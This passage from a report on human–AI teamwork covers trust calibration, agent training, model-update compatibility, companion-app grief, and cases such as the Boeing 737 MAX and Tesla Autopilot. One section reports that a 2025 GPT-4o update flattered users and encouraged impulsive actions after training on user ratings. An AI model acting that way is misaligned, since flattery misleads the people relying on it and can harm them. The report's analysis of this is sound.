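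Trust can rise or fall with experience. *Out of sync* (2026) cites research by Schmutz and colleagues in which trust in AI teammates often fell as people saw how well the AI actually performed. But in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people at first rated a supposed AI below a human in the same role, and the gap had almost disappeared by the third session. In either case, trainers should teach people to match their reliance on an AI to how well it performs.

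### Training the agent to work with people

Developers can also train the agent to suit people. Game-playing agents often train against copies of themselves. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, this can produce a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, but there is no such guarantee when agents must cooperate. If two agents learn to always pass each other on the left in a narrow kitchen, they will work well together but may block a person who goes right.

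Using a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves cooperated well with each other but did much worse with people. An agent trained with a simulated partner based on recordings of human play worked better with people.

Human play is expensive to collect, so many developers simulate a variety of partners instead. Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that variety alone is not enough as teams get larger. *NestRL* (2026) uses nested training to prepare agents for partners who adapt to them. It found that agents trained together could fail with partners from other training runs, even if both had learned the same recipe. Agents from nested training lost much less of their success with unfamiliar partners.

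To test NestRL with people, the researchers had 25 participants play two rounds of five games with each of two agents, and tracked deliveries from game to game. Improvement during a round would be better evidence of adaptation than a high average, because an agent can score well without adapting. But people also improve with practice, so the comparison between agents is necessary.

An agent can also learn from its partner during the task. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes an agent that retrained for five minutes on a person's recent play, but warns that so little training may not improve the agent.

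Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, had more success with a simpler task. Sixty-nine people each worked with a computer agent to agree on names for objects, although each side could see only part of the information. When the person proposed a name, one version of the agent accepted it with this probability:

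min(1, *P*(category | new name) / *P*(category | current name))

If the agent's category for an object had a probability of 0.3 under the new name and 0.6 under the current one, the agent would accept the new name half the time. This agent's names matched the combined information better than those of an agent that rejected every proposal. But they were not significantly different in this respect from those of an agent that accepted every proposal, so the results are clearer evidence for accepting the person's proposals than for using this rule to choose among them.

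### Teams with language-model agents

Language-model agents can do many of their human teammates' tasks, so the division of labor is less obvious than in a drone crew. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images.

People paired with an AI produced 50 percent more ads per worker than people paired with another person. But a human pair has two workers, so a person with an AI made only about three-quarters as many ads as a human pair. Ads made with an AI partner had better text but worse images, and they were more alike. When the ads ran on X, overall performance was similar for both kinds of team.

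People with an AI partner sent 56 percent more messages, delegated 17 percent more work and made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner. Their messages were more often about the task and less often social. Human–AI teams whose messages focused on the task made more and better ads, but the researchers didn't assign a communication style, so more capable people may have both written that way and made better ads. A useful next experiment would test whether training people to give clear instructions and check the images improves the results.

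In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people have to take over from an AI agent. In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an agent that handled some routine chats. Workers could step in whenever they chose, and software alerted them when a chat seemed likely to fail.

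Chats became shorter, but customers gave lower ratings to the kinds of chat the AI could handle. Workers maintained quality when the software alerted them to a technical problem, but were less successful when it alerted them to an upset customer. In those cases, they sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. It seemed to help when workers stepped in before the customer became frustrated.

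Angry customers are harder to satisfy anyway, so the timing may not explain the whole difference. The AI was also a 2024 system, and only 17 percent of chats received a rating. Still, the results suggest that workers should practice recognizing early signs of trouble as well as responding to alerts. Supervising the AI also led workers to give more attention to the chats they handled themselves.

### From one agent to many

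Only some lessons from crews with fixed roles apply to people who supervise many agents. Supervisors still have to share information early and learn how agents fail. But the drone crews couldn't fly the aircraft themselves, so when the pilot failed, they had to keep trying to communicate with it. Supervisors, by contrast, often have to choose between correcting an agent and taking over, as programmers do with coding agents. In *Old Theories, New Teams*, Nols, Ulfert and Gevers argue that traditional team theories don't fully capture teams of people and autonomous agents.

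Swapping roles is also less practical with many agents, especially if their jobs change from one task to the next. A supervisor could do one agent's job for a while to learn what information it needs, but this wouldn't teach the supervisor how to divide their attention among the agents.

One person can supervise only so many agents. If each agent needs help every 40 minutes on average, and each intervention takes 4 minutes, ten agents would take up all of the supervisor's time. Even with five, the supervisor would be busy about half the time, so some agents would have to wait, and a problem that was easy to fix at first could get worse.

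A training exercise for supervisors should involve several agents at once. One agent could ask for help while another makes a serious mistake without raising an alert. The trainer could then measure how long the supervisor takes to notice the mistake, whether they know what the agent has already done, and whether they can finish the job. Repeating the exercise with more agents would show how many that person can safely supervise.

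## Updating a model that people have learned to use

When a developer replaces a model, some of what people have learned about its failures no longer applies. The new version may be more accurate and still lead to more mistakes, because it gets some things wrong that people have stopped checking.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to the hospital soon after discharge. The system is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps accepting its predictions for those patients.

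### The compatibility score

A backward-compatible update stays correct on the cases where users had learned to trust the old version. Developers usually can't track what each user trusts, so Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter standard, under which the new version must be right wherever the old one was. Their compatibility score measures how close an update comes to this:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

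Suppose an old model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and its update is right on 860, but the update is wrong on 60 of the 800 that the old model got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 120 | 80 |

Accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, and compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5 percent. For comparison, if the new model's errors had nothing to do with the old one's, it would keep about 86 percent of the old right answers. If all 140 of its errors were new, it would keep 82.5 percent. (Bansal and colleagues write that the score would then be 0, but that happens only if the new model gets every one of the old 800 wrong.)

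An update can correct more errors than it introduces and still let more errors get past users. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, and users who know where it fails catch 90 percent of them, so 20 get through. An update then corrects 120 of those errors and introduces 60 new ones. Users still catch 90 percent of the 80 old errors that remain, so 8 get through. But they have no reason to look for the new errors and catch only 10 percent of them, so another 54 get through. The total rises from 20 to 62, and it won't fall below 20 until users catch more than 80 percent of the new errors.

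The compatibility score counts every lost case equally, so it can't show whether the new errors fall in cases that users check. If all 60 were in cases that users check anyway, the update would help immediately. Developers therefore need to know which correct answers an update loses, as well as how many.

### Updating Marvin

Bansal and colleagues used Marvin, the AI on the assembly line, to test the effect of updates. Workers played 150 rounds, and at the 75th the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. After a compatible update, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. After an incompatible update, it began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

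Workers with the compatible update earned more than workers whose Marvin never changed, and workers with the incompatible update earned less. The payoffs help explain why. A worker who knew the old error boundary perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round. After a compatible update, that worker would still earn 3.2 cents with the same habits, or 3.4 cents after learning the new boundary. If all of the new version's errors were on objects the worker had learned to accept, a worker who kept the old habits would earn only 0.2 cents (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

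Earnings dipped after the update and then leveled off as workers learned the new boundary. The doctor gets feedback much more slowly, so the same relearning could take years.

### A training penalty for new errors

Ordinary training has no preference for keeping the old model's right answers. Bansal and colleagues add one:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on examples that the old model got right

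If *λ* is 1, a mistake on one of those examples counts twice. The researchers tested the method on predictions of repeat offending, deaths in the hospital and unpaid loans. They trained each old model on 200 examples and each new one on 5,000.

Without the penalty, compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 percent. These scores may be unusually low, since most real updates change the amount of data less. The 40 percent figure is also hard to interpret. It means the new model got wrong 60 percent of the cases the old model got right. Such a model can be more accurate overall only if the old one was right less than 62.5 percent of the time, and the paper reports a measure of performance other than accuracy.

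As *λ* increased, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but further improvements came with larger losses. Two other penalties, which trained the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, did worse because the old model's confidence was often unreliable.

### Compatible updates for language models

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models. Companies often adapt a general model to one job by training a small add-on called an adapter. When they replace the general model, they have to retrain the adapter, even if the job hasn't changed. The researchers made this kind of update with several models and counted negative flips, cases the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

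To reduce negative flips, the researchers trained the new adapter further, to match the new model when it predicted the next piece of text correctly and the old model when it didn't. As a result, the adapter also tends to repeat the old model's mistakes where it can't do better. The researchers consider this an advantage, since users may have learned to work around those mistakes.

The table shows results for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

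| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | New accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips | Negative flips with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 36.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

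In the first row, average accuracy hardly changed even though a tenth of the questions went from right to wrong, which makes the compatibility score about 86 percent. MUSCLE cut these flips by 40 percent.

Making the new model compatible with the old one usually didn't lower its accuracy in these tests. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combined knowledge from both models, though the extra training may have helped too. The clearest drop was 3 points on math, in an update where the old model got only 3.4 percent of problems right and so had little worth keeping. Negative flips in that update were only 2 percent of all problems but more than half of the old model's right answers, so developers should report both percentages.

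The models were small ones from 2023, and each did one task with known answers. A general-purpose chatbot does too many tasks for anyone to list every case it should keep getting right.

### The update that OpenAI rolled back

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

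The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Williams and colleagues had already seen chatbots learn much worse behavior from simulated users' ratings.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and based its decision on the test and trial results. It also didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release.

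### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out at the time that losing the model without warning could be hard on people who relied on it for personal advice. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them plenty of notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

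On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13. It said that newer models had a better personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, 0.1 percent would be 100,000 people. The percentage may also understate demand, since only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o and OpenAI didn't say whether it had counted other users in the total.

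Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users could continue existing conversations, but the replies would come from newer models.

### Grief after companion apps changed

Some users of companion apps describe an update as the loss of someone they knew. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied this with 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika, a companion app, and ChatGPT. They compared the 30 days before and after a major change to each. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The ChatGPT change was the move to GPT-5. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports the results:

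| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), another study by the same group, found that Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed than by losing a favorite app or car, so the difference was specific to grief.

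The Reddit results are good evidence that the changes upset people, but they can't show how many. People who post about an app are probably more attached to it than most users, and upset users may post more after a change. Posts mentioning mental health were also rare. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard working paper in which they rose fivefold on the Replika forum, but only from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of posts.

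In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company altered or ended an AI companion, and analyzed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of them. To account for wider trends, they tracked forums about movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change. Several kinds of distress rose more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or kind of conversation, and when the company offered no help with the transition.

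The distress scores came from software that looked for certain word patterns, so someone writing that their companion had "died" could have affected the scores without being in danger. The finding about help is a correlation across only 19 events. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss. This is stronger evidence for giving notice.

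In 20 of the 30 cases studied, companies didn't adequately explain the change beforehand, although the researchers counted a week's notice of a complete shutdown as adequate. In 22 cases, companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

### Telling a regression from an impression

A user who says that a model has got worse may have noticed new errors, a change of style or a run of bad luck. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of someone's questions correctly, and that person asks 20 questions a week. Even if the model never changes, it will get 13 or fewer right in about 9 percent of weeks. Among a million such users, nearly 90,000 would see results that poor in any given week, and some would post about it.

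Random variation affects formal tests too. If a model gets a question right 90 percent of the time, it has a 9 percent chance (0.9 × 0.1) of being right in one run and wrong in the next. Testers can allow for this by running the old version twice. If 40 of its 800 right answers turn wrong on the second run, and 60 turn wrong with the new version, the update caused only about 20 of those 60.

Each kind of complaint needs a different check:

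| Complaint | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| It gets things wrong that it used to get right | New errors, chance or harder questions | Run the same saved questions several times on both versions |
| It ignores my instructions | The user fitted the prompt to the old model's quirks | Rewrite the prompt for the new model and test again |
| It sounds colder | A change in style, or the user expecting one | Have people compare replies without knowing which version wrote them |
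| It changed overnight, but nobody announced an update | An unannounced update, changed settings or memory, or chance | Repeat the test with memory off, and on a fixed version if there is one |

The first check requires old answers or access to the old model, so people who depend on a chatbot should save some typical questions and good replies before an update. When the difference is a matter of style, the old and new versions may suit different people, and an average rating won't settle which is better.

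Users may be right that a model has gotten worse even when a test finds no decline. In April 2025, the testers who felt that something was off were right, although the measurements hadn't detected it. Even a blind comparison of single replies could have favored the flattering version, because flattery that is pleasant in one reply can be harmful over weeks. When several experienced users independently describe the same change, developers should build a test for it before dismissing the complaint.

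### Releasing an update

For a tool that people rely on, such as the doctor's, a careful release has five steps:

1. Test for new errors. Run both versions on the same cases, list those that went from right to wrong, and look for groups of them, especially where users rarely check. Include tests of behavior such as flattery, and let expert testers delay the release.
2. Announce the change before it takes effect. "Improved accuracy" is no use to the doctor, who needs to read that the new version makes more mistakes on elderly patients. Companion apps should also explain what will happen to existing conversations.
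3. Offer fixed versions. OpenAI gives developers dated versions of many models, such as one of GPT-4o from August 2024, so that they can choose when to switch. Most people who use a chatbot directly don't have this choice.
4. Overlap the old and new versions. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests on both and compare the results, speed and cost before switching. Its business and education customers can turn on some older ChatGPT models for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.
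5. Retrain users on what changed. Show them examples of the new errors, then test whether they catch similar ones. In the 1,000-case example, the old version should stay in use until they catch more than 80 percent.

Bansal and colleagues warn that retraining users may be impractical if updates are frequent or the changes are hard to summarize. Developers could then release updates less often, or train the new model to be compatible with the old one so that users have less to relearn. Updating the decoder in a prosthetic device poses a similar problem, since large changes can disrupt a skill the user has practiced.

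Urgent safety fixes can't wait for all five steps. Do and colleagues found that safety and legal compliance were the most common reasons for changing a companion, accounting for 15 of the 30 cases. A company that has to act at once can still explain the change and offer support the same day.

### How long developers keep old models

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialized versions and image models. Preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In October 2026, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that GPT-4o would shut down on January 14, 2027. Its policy page doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice.

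In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 23, 2026, to January 22, 2027. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it expects to retire each current model, which gives developers more time to plan than the minimum notice alone. For example, it doesn't expect to retire Claude Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027.

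The main argument against keeping old models is cost. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Each model also needs support, testing and safety monitoring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. An old model may also have faults that its successor fixed, and an agreeable model's flattery may most harm the people most attached to it.

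Storing a model is much cheaper than running it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring a retired model back later, but this doesn't help users in the meantime. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic does not promise to do the same for other models.

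People who use a model for work probably need a long overlap between the old and new versions more than permanent access to the old one, because they mainly need to find out where the new version fails. An overlap helps people less if they are attached to the old model. Advance notice and a copy of their conversations may soften the loss for them, but only continued access would prevent it.

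## Judging whether it is fair to ask users to adapt

A developer asks users to adapt when it retrains them after an update, publishes a prompting guide, or tells drivers to watch the road while the car steers. Some of these demands are fair, but others make users compensate for a fault the developer could have fixed.

### The case for asking

Some tools are worth more because they take practice. Frets would help a beginner play the violin in tune, but they would stop an expert from sliding smoothly between notes. The two Cybathlon racers practiced for months to produce clearer brain signals, which gave them control that no decoder could have provided on the first day. A designer who removes everything that is hard to learn may also remove what skilled users value.

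Users also know things that no system can find out by itself, such as whether the manager of the dental clinic is willing to send callers to a competitor.

People who understand a system can also criticize and direct it. Shen and colleagues argue that these users can spot and stop risky behavior after release, and that developers might otherwise rely on short tests done beforehand. The startup founder who tested ChatGPT for flattery by pitching it bad ideas had to suspect flattery first. This is a good reason to teach people how a system fails, but a weaker reason to teach them to work around the failures, because the developer may then never hear about them.

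### The case against asking

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the cognitive scientist Don Norman objects to the habit of blaming accidents on "human error". Investigators often stop when they find someone who did the wrong thing. The company retrains or punishes that person, and the next person makes the same mistake with the same controls. Norman argues that when many people make the same error, the design is usually at fault. He treats deliberate rule-breaking separately, so he isn't claiming that users are never to blame.

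Chatbot users are especially easy to blame for bad answers. Some other prompt would almost always have produced a better answer, so "you prompted it badly" is nearly impossible to disprove. Even when it is true, people who accept that explanation can overlook a defect in the chatbot.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" explains why it is so hard for people to watch an automated system and take over when it fails. People usually end up with this job because designers, who think people are unreliable, automate what they can and leave people the rest. But even motivated people can't watch closely for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had little practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most operator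 training, since their operators rarely have to step in.

A more reliable system can be more dangerous. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver, who has learned to expect trouble, catches 99 percent of them. In a million miles, 10 mistakes get through. An improved version makes one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80 percent, so 20 get through.

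When such an arrangement fails, the person nearest the machine often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses that term for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made the serious mistake of raising the nose when they should have lowered it. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. American headlines still focused on the pilots.

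Elish also attributed part of the problem to the certification rules. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

People don't always blame the operator when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

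Adapting is also harder for some people than for others. Someone who speaks fluent English and has a quiet office can learn to get good results from a voice assistant in an afternoon. The same assistant may be nearly useless to someone whose speech has changed after a stroke. Speech recognition has also made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers.

### Design before warnings

Engineers have a rule for deciding how much to leave to the user. ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, requires designers to reduce risk in three steps, in this order:

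1. Design the hazard out, for example by making a gap too narrow for a finger.
2. Add protection against any hazard that remains, such as a guard or a switch that stops the blade.
3. Warn people about the remaining risk and explain how to use the machine safely.

Designers are not allowed to replace the first two steps with a warning. Training and protective equipment, which the employer usually provides, come after all three. The order makes sense because a guard protects even someone who is tired or distracted, while a warning helps only if the person reads it, remembers it and acts in time.

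A chatbot that books travel could follow the same order. Its developers could first prevent it from reporting a booking without a confirmation number from the airline. They could then add a check that compares the booked dates with the ones the user requested. They would tell users to read the confirmation carefully only after taking both steps.

US product liability law contains a similar rule. The American Law Institute publishes Restatements, influential summaries of the law that courts may choose to follow. The Restatement (Third) of Torts on product liability, published in 1998, says a manufacturer must design out a risk when it reasonably can, instead of relying on a warning that would leave much of the risk in place. This rejected an earlier Restatement's position that a product was not defective if it was safe when people followed its warnings.

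The rule is contested. Under the Third Restatement, most people who sue over a design must show that a reasonable alternative was available when the product was sold. The commentary *Restatement Third, Torts* calls this requirement by far the Restatement's most controversial provision. An injured person may need expensive experts to prove that a better design was possible. Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and Florida's courts use both tests.

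People also disagree about how much usefulness to give up for safety. A blunt kitchen knife is safer than a sharp one, but few cooks would want it. Neither ISO 12100 nor product liability law was written to deal with wasted time or pressure to change an accent. "Design first" is an ethical principle when applied to those burdens, and a developer who ignores it isn't necessarily breaking the law.

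### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer relies on users' reactions without checking them properly. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. MCAS was ordinary control software rather than AI, but like many AI systems, it required people to notice its mistakes and take over.

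MCAS acted on readings from one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused it to repeatedly push a Lion Air plane's nose down until the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, 157 people died in a similar crash in Ethiopia.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and react within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew for a runaway stabilizer (the adjustable part of the tail). But according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator years earlier and had described the result as catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The pilots in both crashes had to deal with those alarms at the same time.

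The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane and landed safely, which is some reason to expect pilots to cope. But an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped them find the solution. The Ethiopian crew did cut power to the stabilizer, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the plane was flying too fast for them to adjust the stabilizer by hand.

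The Lion Air crew had even less chance to prepare, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong financial reason to treat the plane as needing little new skill.

Redesign was feasible. The plane already had two of the sensors, and the new software compares their readings and doesn't activate if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once per event, with a force that pilots can overcome. US regulators also required simulator training. Pilots still have to adapt, but they now practice for a smaller risk that they know about.

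### Supervising Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. On April 25, 2019, a man was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

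The driver had a lot of control over what happened. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot had limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road until he pressed the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. He later agreed that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds, and said he had known that it was his job to stop at signs.

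But he had also expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The car detected the stop sign, the parked car and a pedestrian, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic braking.

Tesla also had plenty of evidence that this driver wasn't supervising the car properly. In three months, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he had ignored its warnings. He had already received one on the final drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains that a driver could cancel a strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive. The owner's manual said to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him turn it on anywhere, including on this two-lane county road.

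After investigating an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check drivers' attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, later concluded that Autopilot combined a high degree of control over the car with weak checks on the driver. It also thought the name "Autopilot" was misleading. The evidence on the name is mixed. In a Tesla-commissioned survey of 675 German drivers, 47 (about 7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. That is a small share, but among a million owners it would be about 70,000 people.

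### What the jury decided

The people who sued Tesla said it should have used maps to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, watched drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied that the driver alone caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. It also said that only one other system, a hands-free one, had used maps this way. This was presumably General Motors' Super Cruise, which also watched the driver with a camera. So two of the three ideas were unusual in 2019 but clearly possible.

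In August 2025, the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and found Tesla one-third to blame, making its share about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* interprets the verdict to mean that the jury agreed Autopilot should have been restricted to suitable roads and should have done more to keep drivers attentive.

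Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still before a federal appeals court in July. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general also filed arguments with the court, and that these arguments overlapped with a failed state bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems.

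The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the strongest case for Tesla. It argues that almost any safety feature encourages a few people to be reckless, and that juries judge old products by what became normal later. Braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions, and more warnings could lead people to ignore them all. Because nobody claimed that every car needed these features, Tesla might have avoided the lawsuit by leaving out driver assistance altogether, including the parts that save lives.

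The last point is a real concern, but Autopilot, unlike an ordinary car, keeps steering while the driver looks for a phone. A company that makes it easier to stop watching the road has more reason to make sure that drivers keep watching. The argument about false alarms is stronger, though it applies only to the braking.

None of these objections addresses the easiest redesign. The car was already counting strikeouts, so Tesla could have suspended Autopilot for longer after each one. One expert for the victims thought a longer suspension would have prevented the crash. Another said the changes in a later recall would have prevented it, because the driver would probably have been suspended from using Autopilot that day.

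It's harder to show that Autopilot caused this crash. The experts admitted that the driver might have reached for his phone in any car, and other people had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. He isn't a clear example of a moral crumple zone either, since he could have prevented the crash just by looking up. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a better example. Elish notes that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the company had disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The safety driver, who had also been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors didn't charge Uber.

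Benavides and Angulo weren't using Autopilot, so they couldn't have protected themselves by taking a course or reading a manual.

### Six questions about a demand

These arguments and cases suggest six questions for judging whether a demand is fair:

1. **Does it come from the task or the design?** Any good assistant would need to know the clinic's holiday dates. Only some models need the manager to put a long policy above the request.
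2. **Could a redesign remove it at reasonable cost?** The cost to users has to be added up. If a quirk costs each of a million people two minutes a week, they lose about 33,000 hours a week between them, which would pay for a lot of engineering.
3. **Can real users meet it?** Developers should test this in realistic conditions, with other alarms going off, and include people who are tired or have given up on the product.
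4. **Who gains and who pays?** The people who pay may include bystanders, or workers whose employer chose the tool.
5. **Will the skill last?** Learning to state a goal clearly is useful with any model, while an update can make a trick worthless.
6. **May users refuse?** A person can stop using a recommender they dislike. It is much harder to refuse a phone system that controls access to a bank account.

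The answers to these questions can conflict, and adding them up would be a mistake. A small burden may be acceptable even if it comes entirely from the design. A demand that most people can't meet is unfair, however much they would gain by meeting it. If failing to meet a demand could kill someone, that demand should not be the main safeguard.

### A prompting quirk, an accent and a driver

The table applies the questions to three demands: putting long documents above a request, changing an accent for a voice system, and supervising a car that steers itself.

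| Question | Prompting quirk | Changed accent | Supervising driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task or design? | Design | Design | Both |
| Could a redesign remove it? | Often, since the product could reorder the text | Largely, with more varied training data | Partly, with limits on roads and longer suspensions |
| Can users meet it? | Yes, once someone tells them | Some can't, and many dislike doing it | For short periods, but few can for hours |
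| Who gains and who pays? | The company saves a little work, and users lose a little time | The company saves on data, and people it already serves badly pay | The company and driver gain, and other road users share the risk |
| Will it last? | Perhaps until the next model | Only while the system has the fault | Attention may fall as the car improves |
| May users refuse? | Usually, with slightly worse results | Often not, if the system controls access to a service | The driver can, but pedestrians can't |

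It is fair to ask people to put up with the quirk for now, as long as the developer tells them about it. A company would waste money building a whole training course around such tricks. If the developer can fix the quirk by moving some text automatically, it should do that instead of writing more advice.

Requiring speakers to change their accent is unfair as a permanent arrangement. Other people can understand these speakers, so the task doesn't require the change. Having to make such changes bothered most of the African American users in the diary study. A tip about speaking clearly can still help while developers improve the system, but the service should also offer a keypad or a person so that users can get the service without following the tip.

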